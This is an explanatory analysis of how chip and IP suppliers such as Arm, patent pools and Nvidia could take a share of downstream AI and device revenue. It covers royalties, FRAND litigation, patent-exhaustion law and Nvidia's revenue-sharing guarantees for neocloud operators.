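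Architecture licences are one limit on what Arm can charge. A customer that can design a core as good as Arm's needs only the instruction set, so it will pay extra for a finished core only up to what designing its own would cost. Suppose that using its own cores saves Qualcomm $3 a chip. ABI Research estimates that Qualcomm's engineering team has 300 people. At an assumed $500,000 each, they cost $150 million a year, and a 10 percent return on the $1.4 billion Qualcomm paid for Nuvia adds $140 million. Qualcomm would break even at about 97 million chips a year. Few companies ship that many advanced chips, but those that do are the customers Arm would most like to charge more. Better performance could also justify the expense at a lower volume.

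Contracts also hold down the rates. A long licence fixes the rate a customer pays for the technology it covers, so Arm can charge more only when the licence expires or if it persuades the customer to adopt a new design at a higher rate. This protects a chipmaker from a rate increase after it has spent years developing a processor. It also means that Arm can't collect much from a sudden boom unless the price of the chip rises.

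The third limit is RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may use without paying a royalty. A company that adopts it still has to design or license cores and adapt its software. Suppose the move costs $2 billion. To recover that in five years, a company shipping 200 million chips a year would have to save $2 a chip, while one shipping 2 million would have to save $200. Arm is therefore unlikely to lose the smaller company for now. But some of the software work needs doing only once, so after one large company has paid for it, others can switch for less, and the most that Arm can safely charge falls for everyone. In October 2026 Qualcomm bought Akeana, a RISC-V start-up, to help it move into AI and data-centre chips. The purchase may improve Qualcomm's bargaining position with Arm even if RISC-V never replaces Arm in phones.

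### Selling chips instead

Arm introduced its own data-centre processor, the AGI CPU, in March 2026. It has orders from several customers running into 2027 and expects the first commercial deliveries in the first quarter of that year. It hopes for up to $2 billion of revenue from the chip in the two fiscal years to March 2028. If royalties continued at their latest rate, they would bring in about $3.4 billion over the five quarters in which Arm expects to deliver the chip.

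In the earlier example, a 5 percent royalty on a $2,000 processor earns Arm $100. If Arm sells the processor itself and spends half the price on making it, it keeps $1,000 before research and other overheads. Even if the sale replaces a licensee's chip and Arm loses the $100 royalty, it is still $900 ahead. But selling chips exposes Arm to risks that royalties don't, because it has to pay for production in advance, compete for scarce factory capacity, and may be left with unsold chips.

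Arm is aiming for $25 billion of revenue in fiscal 2031, according to Quartr's *Arm (ARM) Q2 2025 earnings summary*. *Jury Rules Against Arm Holdings* (Prior, 2026) splits this into $15 billion from the AGI CPU and $10 billion from licensing. If licensing keeps its 97 percent gross margin, it would earn $9.7 billion in gross profit. The chip would need a margin of about 65 percent to match that, and at 50 percent it would earn $7.5 billion. Arm evidently doesn't expect licences and royalties alone to give it the share of data-centre spending it wants, but even on this plan they could still earn more gross profit than the chip.

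Arm's royalties could also suffer if it sells its own chips, because it would be competing with the companies that pay them. Qualcomm (2025) accused Arm of trying to "better position Arm's own products over its long-standing partners'". A licensee worried about this may hesitate to show Arm its plans, and has more reason to invest in RISC-V. In the example, Arm gains $900 by selling one chip of its own, so losing the $100 royalty on nine other chips would cancel the gain. So far the large cloud companies haven't reacted this way, and Arm expects its share of their servers to pass 60 percent by the end of 2026. But those companies mostly design processors for their own use, so they have less to lose from a new competitor than Qualcomm, which sells its processors.

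### Could ASML, TSMC or Nvidia do the same?

Arm's royalty depends on repeated sales, software that ties customers to its instruction set, and designs it can license without manufacturing anything. ASML, TSMC and Nvidia all have repeated sales. Customers pay TSMC for every wafer, so it could collect more by raising the price of the next order. ASML sells machines less often, but it could base a royalty on the number of chips those machines make.

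Nvidia's hold on its customers is the closest to Arm's because it also rests on software. Many AI programs rely on CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its processors, and customers would have to adapt those programs to use another company's chips. ASML and TSMC have a looser hold on their customers. Factories adjust their processes to ASML's machines over years, and a chip designed for TSMC's process needs extensive changes before another foundry can make it.

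The third condition separates Arm from the others. Nvidia could license its processor designs, but it now earns about 75 cents of gross profit on each dollar of hardware it sells, which a royalty of a few percent could not match. TSMC could license its manufacturing methods, but doing so would help a rival foundry. ASML's knowledge is of little use to anyone who can't also obtain the light source, the mirrors and the people who assemble them. These companies can charge for a physical product, which puts them in a stronger position than Arm. Qualcomm already had the designs it needed when Arm went to court, and kept shipping chips throughout the dispute, whereas a chipmaker that falls out with ASML still needs ASML to deliver its next machine.

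## Patent pools, standard patents and the law on downstream royalties

Arm negotiates its royalties with one customer at a time. A phone maker also needs permission from dozens of other companies, whose patents cover how a phone connects to a network or compresses video. Lawyers call these patents standard-essential because anyone who follows a technical standard such as 5G has to use the inventions they cover. Their owners usually promise to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. Shapiro (2001) points out in *Navigating the Patent Thicket* that many standards bodies avoid defining a reasonable royalty because competition authorities might treat that as price fixing. The resulting disputes provide some of the best evidence on how much upstream companies can collectively charge for one downstream product.

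### How a patent pool works

A patent pool lets a manufacturer buy one licence instead of dozens. American aircraft makers formed one in 1917. Access Advance runs one today for HEVC, a video compression standard used in products such as phones and 4K televisions. Its *HEVC Advance Program Overview* (2026) sets out the steps.

An owner first submits its patents to independent law firms, which check whether each patent has at least one essential claim, meaning one that nobody could avoid infringing while following the standard. Manufacturers then pay a single royalty on each device, however many of the patents it uses. The pool gives every essential patent a number of points, with a limit for patents on the same invention, and divides the income among owners in proportion to their points. If the pool had $200 million to distribute, an owner with 3 percent of the points would get $6 million.

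The table gives some of the rates from July 2026 for companies that keep to their licence terms and display the pool's logo.

| Product | Royalty in richer countries | Royalty elsewhere | Most a company pays in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, tablet or laptop | $0.50 | $0.25 | $45m |
| 4K television, $300 or less | $1.00 | $0.50 | $30m |
| 4K television, over $600 | $1.50 | $0.75 | $30m |
| Blu-ray disc | $0.028 | $0.014 | $3.75m |

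The royalty is the same on a $100 phone as on a $1,000 phone, so the pool gains nothing when phones become more expensive. At 50 cents per phone, a company reaches the $45 million cap after 90 million phones. If it sells 180 million, it pays nothing extra for the last 90 million, and its average royalty falls to 25 cents. For a company above the cap, the royalty works like a fixed fee and gives it no reason to raise its prices. The pool also rewards companies for joining early, since those that signed by the end of June avoided a 25 percent increase, according to Access Advance's *Provides New Licensees the Opportunity to Join at Current Royalty Rates* (2026).

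Avanci runs a similar scheme for cars. It charges $32 for each vehicle with a 5G connection, or $29 if the carmaker signed early, and the licence covers the 2G to 5G patents of more than 75 owners. It replaces over 7,500 separate licences, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Supreme Court clears the road for platform rate claims*, which is the number needed for 100 carmakers to license from 75 owners each. Avanci's 4G and 5G programmes together cover more than 250 million vehicles, according to ip fray's *Avanci Vehicle 4G, 5G programs reach major China milestone* (2026). Qualcomm, one of the owners, also licenses its own patents for $5 a vehicle. If each of the other 74 charged $1, a carmaker licensing from all 75 separately would pay $79 a vehicle.

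### When pooling lowers the price

Shapiro bases the case for patent pools on Cournot's example of copper and zinc. With the same figures as before, two essential patents that cost a total of 66.7 when licensed separately would cost 50 from a pool, and their owners' joint profit would rise from 2,222 to 2,500.

The result reverses if the patents are substitutes. Suppose a manufacturer needs only one of two patents, and licensing costs the owners nothing. The owners undercut each other until the royalty is close to zero. If they form a pool, they stop competing and can charge 50.

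A regulator may find it hard to tell whether a pool contains substitute or essential patents. *Efficient Patent Pools* (Lerner and Tirole, 2004) proposes a partial solution, which is to let members also license their patents outside the pool. If the patents are substitutes, one owner can offer its patent for 49 and take all the pool's business, so the high price collapses. If they are essential, a manufacturer would have to pay 66.7 to buy both separately, so it stays with the pool at 50. Separate licensing therefore tends to break up pools of substitutes while doing little harm to pools of essential patents. *Cooperative Marketing Agreements Between Competitors* (Lerner, Tirole and Strojwas, 2003) found that real pools fit this reasoning, since those with substitute patents were unlikely to allow independent licensing. Access Advance requires its members to offer separate licences on request.

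American authorities have used the same distinction. The Justice Department approved a pool for MPEG-2, an earlier video standard, in which an independent expert would check that the nine owners' patents were essential. But in 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) challenged a pool formed by Summit and VISX, two makers of lasers for eye surgery. The companies shared a fee each time a surgeon used one of the lasers, and the FTC considered their patents to be in competition. The companies argued that each had patents that blocked the other, but they settled and dissolved the pool.

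Even a good pool may fail to attract every owner. In the earlier example, four monopolists each earned 400 on their own, and a pool of all four would earn each of them 625. If one stays out, the outsider and the pool set their prices as two monopolists and earn 1,111 each. The pool's three members split their 1,111 and get only 370 each, less than the 400 they would earn without a pool. A FRAND promise helps by limiting what an outsider can charge.

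Owners may also form more than one pool. Shapiro notes that makers of DVD players needed licences from two. Video streaming services now face the same problem, because Access Advance and Avanci both run pools for them. At least 16 owners belong to both, according to Streaming Media's *Avanci Video Signs First Licensee and Publishes Rates* (2026). A service that takes licences from both can ask for an offset to avoid paying twice for the same patents. But each pool also has patents the other lacks, so some royalty stacking remains.

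### What to take a percentage of

Suppose a $400 phone contains a $20 modem, the chip that connects it to the network. A 5 percent royalty is $1 on the modem's price and $20 on the phone's. In principle, a lower rate can offset the larger royalty base, since 0.25 percent of the phone's price is also $1. But negotiators and courts often rely on percentages from earlier licences, which are hard to convert from one base to another.

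Patent owners prefer to base royalties on the phone's price because people value the connection for what they can do with the whole phone. Manufacturers object that if a better camera adds $100 to the price, a 5 percent royalty rises by $5. The same objection applied to Arm's plan to charge on finished devices. American appeal courts have often told trial courts to start from the smallest saleable part that contains the invention, partly because a jury that sees the revenue from a whole product may award too much. They have also accepted evidence from real licences that based royalties on the finished product's price.

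Cao points out in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that a connection isn't 100 times more valuable in a $50,000 car than in a $500 phone. Yet a 5 percent royalty would bring in $2,500 from the car and $25 from the phone. Avanci avoids this disparity by charging a flat fee. In its review of Avanci's 5G programme, the Justice Department cited an estimate that carmakers earned $670 from connectivity per vehicle in the United States. A $32 fee would be about 5 percent of that.

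A flat fee can still be too high, and Tesla says Avanci's $32 fee is. It asked an English court to declare that the fee was not FRAND and to set a lower one. Lower courts threw the claim out, partly because Avanci owns none of the patents and has made no FRAND promise itself. In July 2026 the UK Supreme Court unanimously let the case go ahead in *Tesla, Inc and another (Appellants) v InterDigital Patent Holdings, Inc and others* (2026). It found a serious argument that patent owners remain bound by their FRAND promises when they license through a pool, but it did not decide whether the fee was too high.

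Streaming pools collect royalties even further downstream. Avanci offers services a license for 1.6 to 2 percent of their revenue, including advertising, depending on how many video technologies they use. This is similar to the revenue share an AI supplier might want, but a service can choose to pay 12 to 15 cents a month per user instead. The fee per user costs less once a service earns more than $7.50 a month from each user. A service that earns $15 would pay at most 1 percent of its revenue this way. Access Advance counts subscriptions, but it charges services that rely purely on advertising by their number of users, not their revenue. Avanci signed its first streaming customer only in February 2026, so there is little evidence yet that services will accept such terms.

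### Qualcomm and the Federal Trade Commission

Qualcomm, which sells modems as well as licensing patents, charged royalties of up to 5 percent of the phone's price. It later capped the price used in this calculation at $400, which limited the royalty to $20 per phone. It licensed phone makers but not rival chipmakers, and it refused to sell modems to phone makers without a patent licence.

The FTC sued Qualcomm in 2017, arguing that phone makers accepted excessive royalties because they couldn't risk losing Qualcomm's modems, and that this hurt rival chipmakers. Suppose this pressure raises the royalty from $10 to $15 a phone. A phone maker pays the extra $5 even if it buys a rival's modem. Qualcomm can cut the price of its own modem by $5 so that its customers pay no more than before, but phone makers that use a rival's modem still pay $5 more.

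A district judge ruled for the FTC in 2019, but the Ninth Circuit appeal court reversed the decision in August 2020. It reasoned that Qualcomm charged the same royalty whichever company made the modem, so the royalty did not favour Qualcomm's own modems. It held that competition law did not require Qualcomm to license its rivals, and that a broken FRAND promise would normally be a matter for contract or patent law. The court also held that the law did not require Qualcomm to base its royalty on the modem.

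The court's point about equal royalties does not fully answer the FTC's argument, because Qualcomm receives the extra $5 and its rivals do not. But the ruling suggests that competition law allows an American supplier to impose a high charge on a customer's finished product unless somebody can show that the charge harms competition.

### How much phone makers pay

Estimates of the total royalty on a phone differ enormously. *The Smartphone Royalty Stack* (2014), by Ann Armstrong, Joseph Mueller and Timothy Syrett, adds up the royalties on each technology, including the network connection, Wi-Fi and video. A 2018 article by Alexander Galetovic, Stephen Haber and Lew Zaretzki instead estimates the industry's cumulative royalties from the money patent owners had received.

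| | Armstrong and colleagues | Galetovic and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Rates that owners had announced or courts had set | Royalty income of patent owners |
| Result | About $120 on a $400 phone | About 3.4% of phone sales |
| As a share of a $400 phone | 30% | 3.4% |
| In dollars on a $400 phone | $120 | $13.60 |

An announced royalty is an opening offer, and many patent owners never collect it. Suppose 20 owners each announce a royalty of $6, for a total of $120. Ten never ask for payment, and five accept a license to the phone maker's own patents instead of payment. The other five negotiate and settle for about $2.70 each, so the phone maker pays about $13.50 in cash.

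Neither method measures the whole burden. Counting cash leaves out the value of patents that companies exchange and the royalties that some manufacturers owe but have not paid. A new phone maker with no patents to trade could pay well above the average. But cash is the better guide to what upstream owners can collect, and it suggests that adding up AI suppliers' demands would greatly exaggerate their eventual income.

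Judges who set royalties have not settled the question either. In 2025 the English Court of Appeal decided Apple should pay the patent owner Optis 15 cents a phone. Bristows' *UK Court of Appeal overturns and re-decides FRAND royalty* notes that this implied total royalties of about 6.3 percent of Apple's average price of $625, or roughly $39 a phone. The award came to $502 million, almost nine times the trial judge's $56.43 million. McDermott's *UK Supreme Court Sets Aside Award in Optis v. Apple* (2026) reports that the UK Supreme Court set aside both figures on 2 December 2026, so the High Court must work out the royalty again.

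Courts in Germany and England, ruling within days of each other, reached very different payments in a dispute between Samsung and the Chinese company ZTE. According to WilmerHale's *FRAND Quarterly* (2026), a Munich court assumed that all cellular patents together were worth 8 percent of an average phone price of $170, or $13.60. It gave ZTE 5.7 percent of that, about 77 cents a phone, and after several adjustments said it would have set a payment of $640 million. An English judge started from ZTE's 2020 licence with Apple, raised the rate because American sanctions had weakened ZTE when it signed, and arrived at $392 million. WilmerHale notes that the Munich court cited no evidence for its 8 percent. A patent owner's income may therefore depend heavily on where it sues.

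### What American patent law prevents

A patent owner can usually collect only once on each item. Under a rule called exhaustion, the owner's patent rights in an item end when the owner, or a licensee with the owner's permission, sells it.

The US Supreme Court applied the rule to computer chips in *Quanta v. LG Electronics* (2008). LG had licensed Intel to make chips under its patents. Quanta bought the chips and combined them with other companies' parts, and LG sued Quanta for infringement. The court ruled that Intel's authorised sale had exhausted LG's patents. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), Lexmark had sold toner cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed not to reuse them. The court ruled that Lexmark could not use its patents against a company that refilled and resold the cartridges, even if Lexmark had first sold them abroad. Lexmark could still try to enforce its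 contracts with the original customers.

Patent exhaustion gave Qualcomm a strong reason not to license rival chipmakers. If it had licensed them, it could no longer have used the same patents to charge the phone makers that bought their chips. Similarly, if Nvidia sold a processor to a cloud company, exhaustion would stop it from using its patents to demand royalties from a lab that rents the processor. Nvidia would need a contract, and a contract normally binds only those who sign it. A lease avoids exhaustion because the supplier never sells the processor.

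Patent royalties also have to end when the patent expires. In *Brulotte v. Thys* (1964), farmers had agreed to keep paying royalties on patented hop-picking machines after the patents expired, and the Supreme Court refused to enforce the later payments. It kept the rule in *Kimble v. Marvel* (2015). Marvel had promised the inventor of a Spider-Man web-shooting toy 3 percent of sales with no end date, but it could stop paying when the patent expired.

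The court in *Kimble* described several ways around the rule. The parties can spread payments for use before a patent expires over the years after it expires, or continue the royalty until the last of several patents expires. They can also charge for something other than a patent, such as a trade secret. The rule would therefore be only a modest obstacle for a company like ASML, which keeps developing new technology and has much unpatented know-how.

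The law also limits royalties on products that don't use the patent owner's invention. Hazeltine insisted on a percentage of Zenith's total sales of radios and televisions, whether or not they used its patents. In *Zenith v. Hazeltine* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled that an owner misuses its patents if it makes such a royalty a condition of the licence. The two sides may still agree to a royalty on total sales because it saves them from checking every product. A chip designer and a lab could therefore agree on a royalty of 1 percent of all the lab's revenue, but the designer couldn't use its patents to force the lab to pay on models that run entirely on other companies' chips.

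European Union law differs in several ways that matter here:

- A sale exhausts patent rights only if it takes place within the European Economic Area, so an owner may be able to block imports of goods it sold more cheaply elsewhere.
- Parties can agree to royalties that continue after a patent ends, provided the licensee is free to terminate the contract. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this approach in *Genentech v. Hoechst* (2016).
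- An owner of standard-essential patents can break competition law by seeking a ban on a manufacturer's products before negotiating properly, as the same court held in *Huawei v. ZTE* (2015).
- A dominant company can break the law by charging an unfairly high price, even if it excludes no rival. Authorities seldom bring such cases, but American competition law has no equivalent rule.

### Royalties on discoveries

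Biotechnology offers the closest precedent for a supplier that wants a share of what its customers earn using its technology. In the 1990s, some owners of patented research tools asked for reach-through royalties, a percentage of sales of any product that scientists discovered with the tools. The tool might be a genetically altered mouse or a method of testing chemicals, and a drug discovered with it might contain nothing that the patent covered.

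Such a royalty helps a young company, which can use an expensive tool now and pay only if it finds something. But drug discovery requires many tools. If ten owners each took 2 percent of sales, the developer would owe 20 percent before it had recovered the cost of its clinical trials. Shapiro discusses a 1998 article by Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg, who called this kind of problem a "tragedy of the anticommons", in which a resource is underused because too many people can refuse permission to use it.

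DuPont controlled Cre-lox, a technique for altering genes in chosen tissues of a mouse, and wanted rights connected to later discoveries made with it. Many scientists and universities objected. In 1998 their largest funder, the US National Institutes of Health, negotiated terms that let its own scientists and those it funded use the technique for non-commercial research without giving DuPont those rights. The next year it issued guidelines discouraging such reach-through terms for tools that its grants had paid for.

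Companies had other ways to avoid paying. John Walsh, Ashish Arora and Wesley Cohen interviewed people in industry and universities for a 2003 study of research-tool patents. They found that patents rarely stopped a worthwhile project, and that researchers who didn't buy licences invented alternatives, used public tools, worked abroad or infringed. An owner may never learn that a company used its tool, especially if that happened years before the drug went on sale.

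The law did not forbid these royalties outright. In *Bayer v. Housey* (2002), a federal court in Delaware found that they were not patent misuse because the patent owner had not made them a condition of its licence. An AI lab that asked for a share of any drug discovered with its model would probably have to offer an alternative too, for commercial reasons if not legal ones. A chip supplier would find it harder to collect such a share, because the drug company would be its customer's customer and might have used several models on several kinds of chip.

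### Could AI suppliers pool their claims?

AI suppliers need a pool less than patent owners do, because a supplier can refuse to deliver its goods, whereas a patent owner has to sue.

Suppliers of complementary goods could still gain by agreeing on one price for the whole bundle, but probably not during a shortage. In the earlier example, when one of the two monopolists could make only 20 units, the final price was 80. A single owner would charge the same, so a pool would let the two firms settle how to divide their joint profit of 1,600 but wouldn't increase that profit or lower the price. It would do both only when they had enough capacity to sell more.

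Competition law would be a serious obstacle even then. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron sell substitutes for one another's memory, so setting a joint price would make them a cartel. Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) pleaded guilty in the United States in 2005 to fixing memory prices and agreed to fines of $300 million and $185 million. ASML and TSMC would have a better case because they don't compete with each other. But if a pool included Nvidia, its members would have to explain why Nvidia's accelerators were essential when AMD and Google design alternatives. Regulators would also want customers to be able to buy each product separately, and they would worry about the members discussing output.

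A pool limited to patents would be easier to defend. It might cover the standards for high-bandwidth memory or for connecting chips within a package. If owners of AI hardware patents collected 3.4 percent of Nvidia's data-centre sales, the average royalty rate that Galetovic and colleagues found for phones, they would receive about $3.7 billion a quarter. That would be a little over 4 percent of Nvidia's gross profit, divided among all the owners. Nvidia could reduce the payments by offering its own patents in exchange. A supplier that wants much more would have to raise the price of its goods or negotiate a contract with a direct customer.

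## Nvidia and the cloud companies: taking a share of customers' revenue

Nvidia began offering contracts of this kind to neoclouds in 2026. Under a programme it announced in July, a neocloud buys Nvidia's systems at the usual price and rents them out by the hour. Nvidia promises to rent whatever capacity the neocloud can't sell, at rates agreed in advance, and in return takes part of the rental income. In its announcement, Nvidia called this income a "recurring, usage-linked earnings stream".

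The promise matters because neoclouds borrow most of the money for their processors. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) explains that lenders usually insist on a five-year contract backed by one of the largest cloud companies. AI start-ups often want to rent for a year or less, so a neocloud that serves them struggles to get a loan. Nvidia's promise typically lasts six years and lets lenders rely on Nvidia's credit rating instead of the start-ups'.

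The first two partners were Sharon AI and Firmus. Sharon AI plans to install up to 40,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors in 72 megawatts of new data-centre capacity in Australia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers to take a cut of AI cloud revenue*. Firmus is building a campus in Batam, Indonesia, that should grow to 360 megawatts and up to 170,000 processors. None of the companies has published how they split the revenue. Sharon AI has also promised a share of its revenue to an investor, in a deal worth up to $200 million.

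### What Nvidia takes from an hour of rental

Nishball and colleagues illustrate the split with invented but plausible terms. In the first year, the neocloud rents out each GB300 for $6.75 an hour and Nvidia guarantees $3.68. The neocloud keeps everything up to the guaranteed rate, and Nvidia takes 40 percent of the rest:

($6.75 − $3.68) × 40% = $1.23

That leaves the neocloud $5.52. Both the rental price and the guarantee fall in later years, and Nvidia takes an average of about 18 percent of the rental income over the six years. Nvidia's actual share may be larger. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pulls Back on AI Cloud Financing Plan as Antitrust Questions Mount* (2026) cites a report that Nvidia could receive 50 percent of revenue above the threshold, which in this example would be $1.54 an hour, or 23 percent of the rental price.

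The table shows what happens at other rental prices in the first year. The last row assumes that Nvidia can use or resell the hour at the market price.

| Market price per hour | Neocloud receives | Nvidia gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| $6.75 | $5.52 | +$1.23 |
| $5.00 | $4.47 | +$0.53 |
| $3.68 | $3.68 | $0 |
| $2.50 | $3.68 | −$1.18 |

Nvidia takes no share of revenue below the guaranteed rate, so the contract works more like a profit share than an ordinary revenue share and is less likely to make a low-margin business unviable.

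The programme's first partners would add little to Nvidia's income. If Sharon AI and Firmus installed all 210,000 processors and rented them out around the clock at the first-year price, Nvidia's share would be about $2.3 billion a year. At its latest rate of sales, Nvidia could raise the same amount by increasing its data-centre prices by 0.5 percent.

### Rent or an insurance premium?

In the model by Nishball and colleagues, a neocloud that rents to customers for a year at a time earns an annual return of 25.4 percent with Nvidia's guarantee and 40.7 percent without it. The neocloud gives up that difference of about 15 percentage points only if it could have borrowed without the guarantee, and Nishball and colleagues say that without it "there would be no cluster". A few neoclouds do have an alternative, because they have persuaded customers to pay up to the whole value of a contract in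 advance, so Nvidia can't charge them much for a guarantee.

The guarantee mainly protects the lenders. If a neocloud had to rent all its capacity to Nvidia at the guaranteed rates, its return would be about zero or slightly negative, but it could still repay its loans. Even then, lenders want at least $1.30 of cash coming in for every dollar due. They typically lend 70 to 80 percent of the equipment's value.

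The neocloud gets cheaper borrowing in return for part of what it pays. Nishball and colleagues calculate that raising the cost of finance from 5.62 to 10 percent, roughly what a leading neocloud would pay without a strong backer, cuts its pre-tax profit from 14.8 to 5.4 percent of revenue. A guarantee that removed the whole difference in borrowing costs would therefore be worth about 9 percent of revenue, half of Nvidia's average take. This comparison is rough because the two calculations may assume different rental prices, and the guarantee is worth more to a company that couldn't borrow at all without it.

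Nvidia's rent can also be estimated from the risk it takes. Suppose the market price will be either $6.75 or $2, so that Nvidia either gains $1.23 or loses $1.68 an hour. It breaks even if the chance of the low price is 42 percent. If the chance is only 10 percent, it gains 94 cents an hour on average. Some of that is compensation for risk rather than rent. A company that insures houses in many cities can expect few of them to burn down in the same year, but a slump in AI would hit all the neoclouds at once, just as Nvidia's own sales were falling. Any insurer would charge extra to cover losses that arrive together like this.

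Nvidia also profits from selling the processors. At its gross margin of about 75 percent, a guarantee that leads to an extra $100 million sale earns Nvidia about $75 million in gross profit before it takes any share of the rental income, so it could afford to offer the guarantee for free. But if Nvidia can sell every processor it makes, the guarantee only changes who buys them.

The evidence is mixed on how much Nvidia needs the neoclouds. *‘I don’t even need you guys’* (Dina, 2026) recounts a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told his finance team the big cloud companies planned to use other chips. Nvidia had therefore committed to buy more wafers and memory than it needed. In October, though, Huang reportedly told neocloud executives that he could give all their capacity to Elon Musk, which may have been a bargaining tactic. He also complained that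 the neoclouds were charging too little, which matters to Nvidia because it takes a share of their revenue above the guaranteed rate.

The value of the guarantee can change quickly too. Bonds from CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, yielded about 10 percent in July, and some yielded over 15 percent by late October (Parekh 2026, *AI*). By then, a neocloud should have been willing to pay more for Nvidia's guarantee, but Nvidia was also more likely to have to honour it, so the same 18 percent would have contained less rent. Nvidia's share probably includes some rent, but how much depends on confidential terms and on how likely a slump is.

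### What the August filing shows

In its report for the quarter ended 26 July 2026, Nvidia disclosed $36 billion of commitments to rent capacity from AI cloud companies. A cloud company can withdraw the capacity at any time and sell it to someone who pays more, and Nvidia's commitment shrinks as other customers or its own researchers use the capacity. Nvidia receives a share of the revenue only "if certain criteria are met", which the filing does not describe. Nvidia may therefore carry some of the risk that no one else rents the capacity, without receiving any revenue in return.

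The filing lists several other promises to support data centres:

| Commitment | Maximum | When Nvidia has to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Renting capacity from AI clouds | $36bn | When nobody else uses the capacity |
| Data-centre leases Nvidia has signed for others | $20bn | If it can't pass the leases on |
| Guarantees of AI clouds' leases | $3.5bn | If the cloud defaults |
| Guarantees for an OpenAI campus in Ohio | $105bn | If OpenAI's affiliate defaults |

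These add up to $164.5 billion. Nvidia has also invested or agreed to invest more than $7 billion in AI clouds, which brings the total to the figure in The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*. That headline is somewhat misleading, since over 60 percent of the money concerns OpenAI, which is not a neocloud. Only the $36 billion falls under the contracts that can give Nvidia a share of cloud revenue.

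Nvidia receives exclusivity instead of revenue for its Ohio guarantee. OpenAI is leasing 4.25 gigawatts of capacity from SB Energy, a developer controlled by SoftBank, and Nvidia guarantees parts of the lease and power payments. The site will host only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. The guarantee takes effect in nine phases, the first expected in fiscal 2029, and declines over each 20-year lease. It ends early if OpenAI obtains a good enough credit rating. Until then, OpenAI can't easily threaten to fill the site with a rival's processors, so Nvidia may recover the value of its guarantee through the prices it charges for several generations of chips.

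### The paused deals

In late August, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had paused some deals under the programme less than two months after launching it. According to the summary in Newtalk's *營收分成引疑慮 傳輝達暫停AI雲端融資計畫部分交易* (2026), Nvidia had told some cloud companies that they could rent only to customers it approved. It also wanted them to divide the capacity among several smaller AI companies instead of renting it all to one large customer. Some partners objected that they should choose their own customers. Nishball and colleagues, by contrast, had written in July that a neocloud could rent to anyone on any reasonable terms.

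Nvidia had a commercial reason to want many small renters. It depends on a few large buyers. According to the filing, three direct customers supplied 44 percent of its revenue in the first half of the fiscal year. The biggest cloud companies also design their own chips. Supporting smaller customers gives Nvidia other buyers, which improves its bargaining position with the large ones. That improvement may be worth more to Nvidia than its share of the rental income.

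Some Nvidia employees had told customers that the programme might attract competition regulators' attention. Nvidia would sell the processors, finance their purchase, take part of the income from them and influence who could use them. The Qualcomm case suggests that a high charge alone would probably be lawful in the United States. The control over renters and the exclusivity in Ohio are riskier, because a court could ask whether they keep customers from rival chipmakers, as one did about United Shoe Machinery's leases. Nvidia could defend the exclusivity by arguing that a company that guarantees a lease has some reason to want equipment on the site that it could reuse or resell if the tenant defaulted.

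Regulators were already looking into Nvidia, though not over revenue sharing. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that the US Justice Department was investigating whether the company made it harder to switch suppliers and penalised buyers that didn't use its chips exclusively. Nvidia replied that it won business on merit. A year later, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law in connection with its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company.

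Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that the new model was "still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand" (*Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*). Nvidia was denying that it had ended the programme, which the Journal had not claimed, and its statement leaves open whether it had paused individual deals. Dina gives a further reason for a pause, reporting that about a month after the launch Huang and Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, had begun to doubt the returns on some deals, and that Huang asked staff to find a way to judge whether the guarantees were worth it.

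### After the November results

Nvidia's maximum exposure under its guarantees had risen by $9.5 billion to $118 billion when it reported results in November, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). This total excludes the commitments to rent capacity. Up to $105 billion of the guarantees still concerned OpenAI, and Nvidia had paid nothing under any guarantee by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). That leaves about $13 billion for other partners, up from $3.5 billion three months earlier. So Nvidia was still expanding its support in some form after the reported pause.

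Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports that, according to Kress, a guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, and that this condition covers the OpenAI deal. According to the August filing, however, each guarantee in that deal generally takes effect when the relevant lease begins. Kress may have been describing what Nvidia requires before it backs a project. Either way, Nvidia would reach the $118 billion ceiling only after years of construction.

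Kress was then interim chief executive, as Huang had resigned earlier that month, and the Journal expected her to cut back the financing further. But Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, as NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). Huang had already begun to cut back in October, before he resigned, by telling neoclouds to get their customers to pay upfront. That would put more of the risk on the companies that rent the processors.

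Firmus shows how much a neocloud may still need Nvidia. It hoped to raise up to $5.5 billion by listing on the Australian stock exchange, but dropped the plan in October after failing to win over global investors. *Huang* (Dina, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia was then discussing investing hundreds of millions of dollars in the company. Such a partner has weak alternatives to a deal with Nvidia, so it may accept a high revenue share, but it is also among the most likely to call on the guarantee.

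### Owning part of the customer

Nvidia can also share in downstream profits by owning stakes in its customers. Its portfolio was worth nearly $100 billion by October and included OpenAI, Anthropic and SB Energy, according to Parekh. Nvidia put $30 billion into one OpenAI funding round. The Journal counted 129 venture deals involving Nvidia in a year, up from 49 in 2023, and these made up 27 percent of the value of all venture deals worldwide.

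A shareholder gets part of the profit, so nobody has to define AI revenue or count tokens. But Nvidia captures no rent if it pays $30 billion for a stake worth $30 billion. It captures rent only if the lab sells the stake for less than it is worth, for example to get early access to scarce processors. If the lab accepts $20 billion for that stake, Nvidia has in effect charged $10 billion extra for its chips. Nvidia might also know more than other investors about which labs are growing, since it sees their orders, but profit from better information is not rent on a scarce input.

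The shares may still have been very profitable. Nvidia reported $24.1 billion of other income in the first half of its fiscal year, which includes investment gains and interest. A 1 percent royalty on Anthropic's revenue would have brought in far less. But gains on shares can reverse, and they reflect what investors expect AI to earn rather than what it has already earned.

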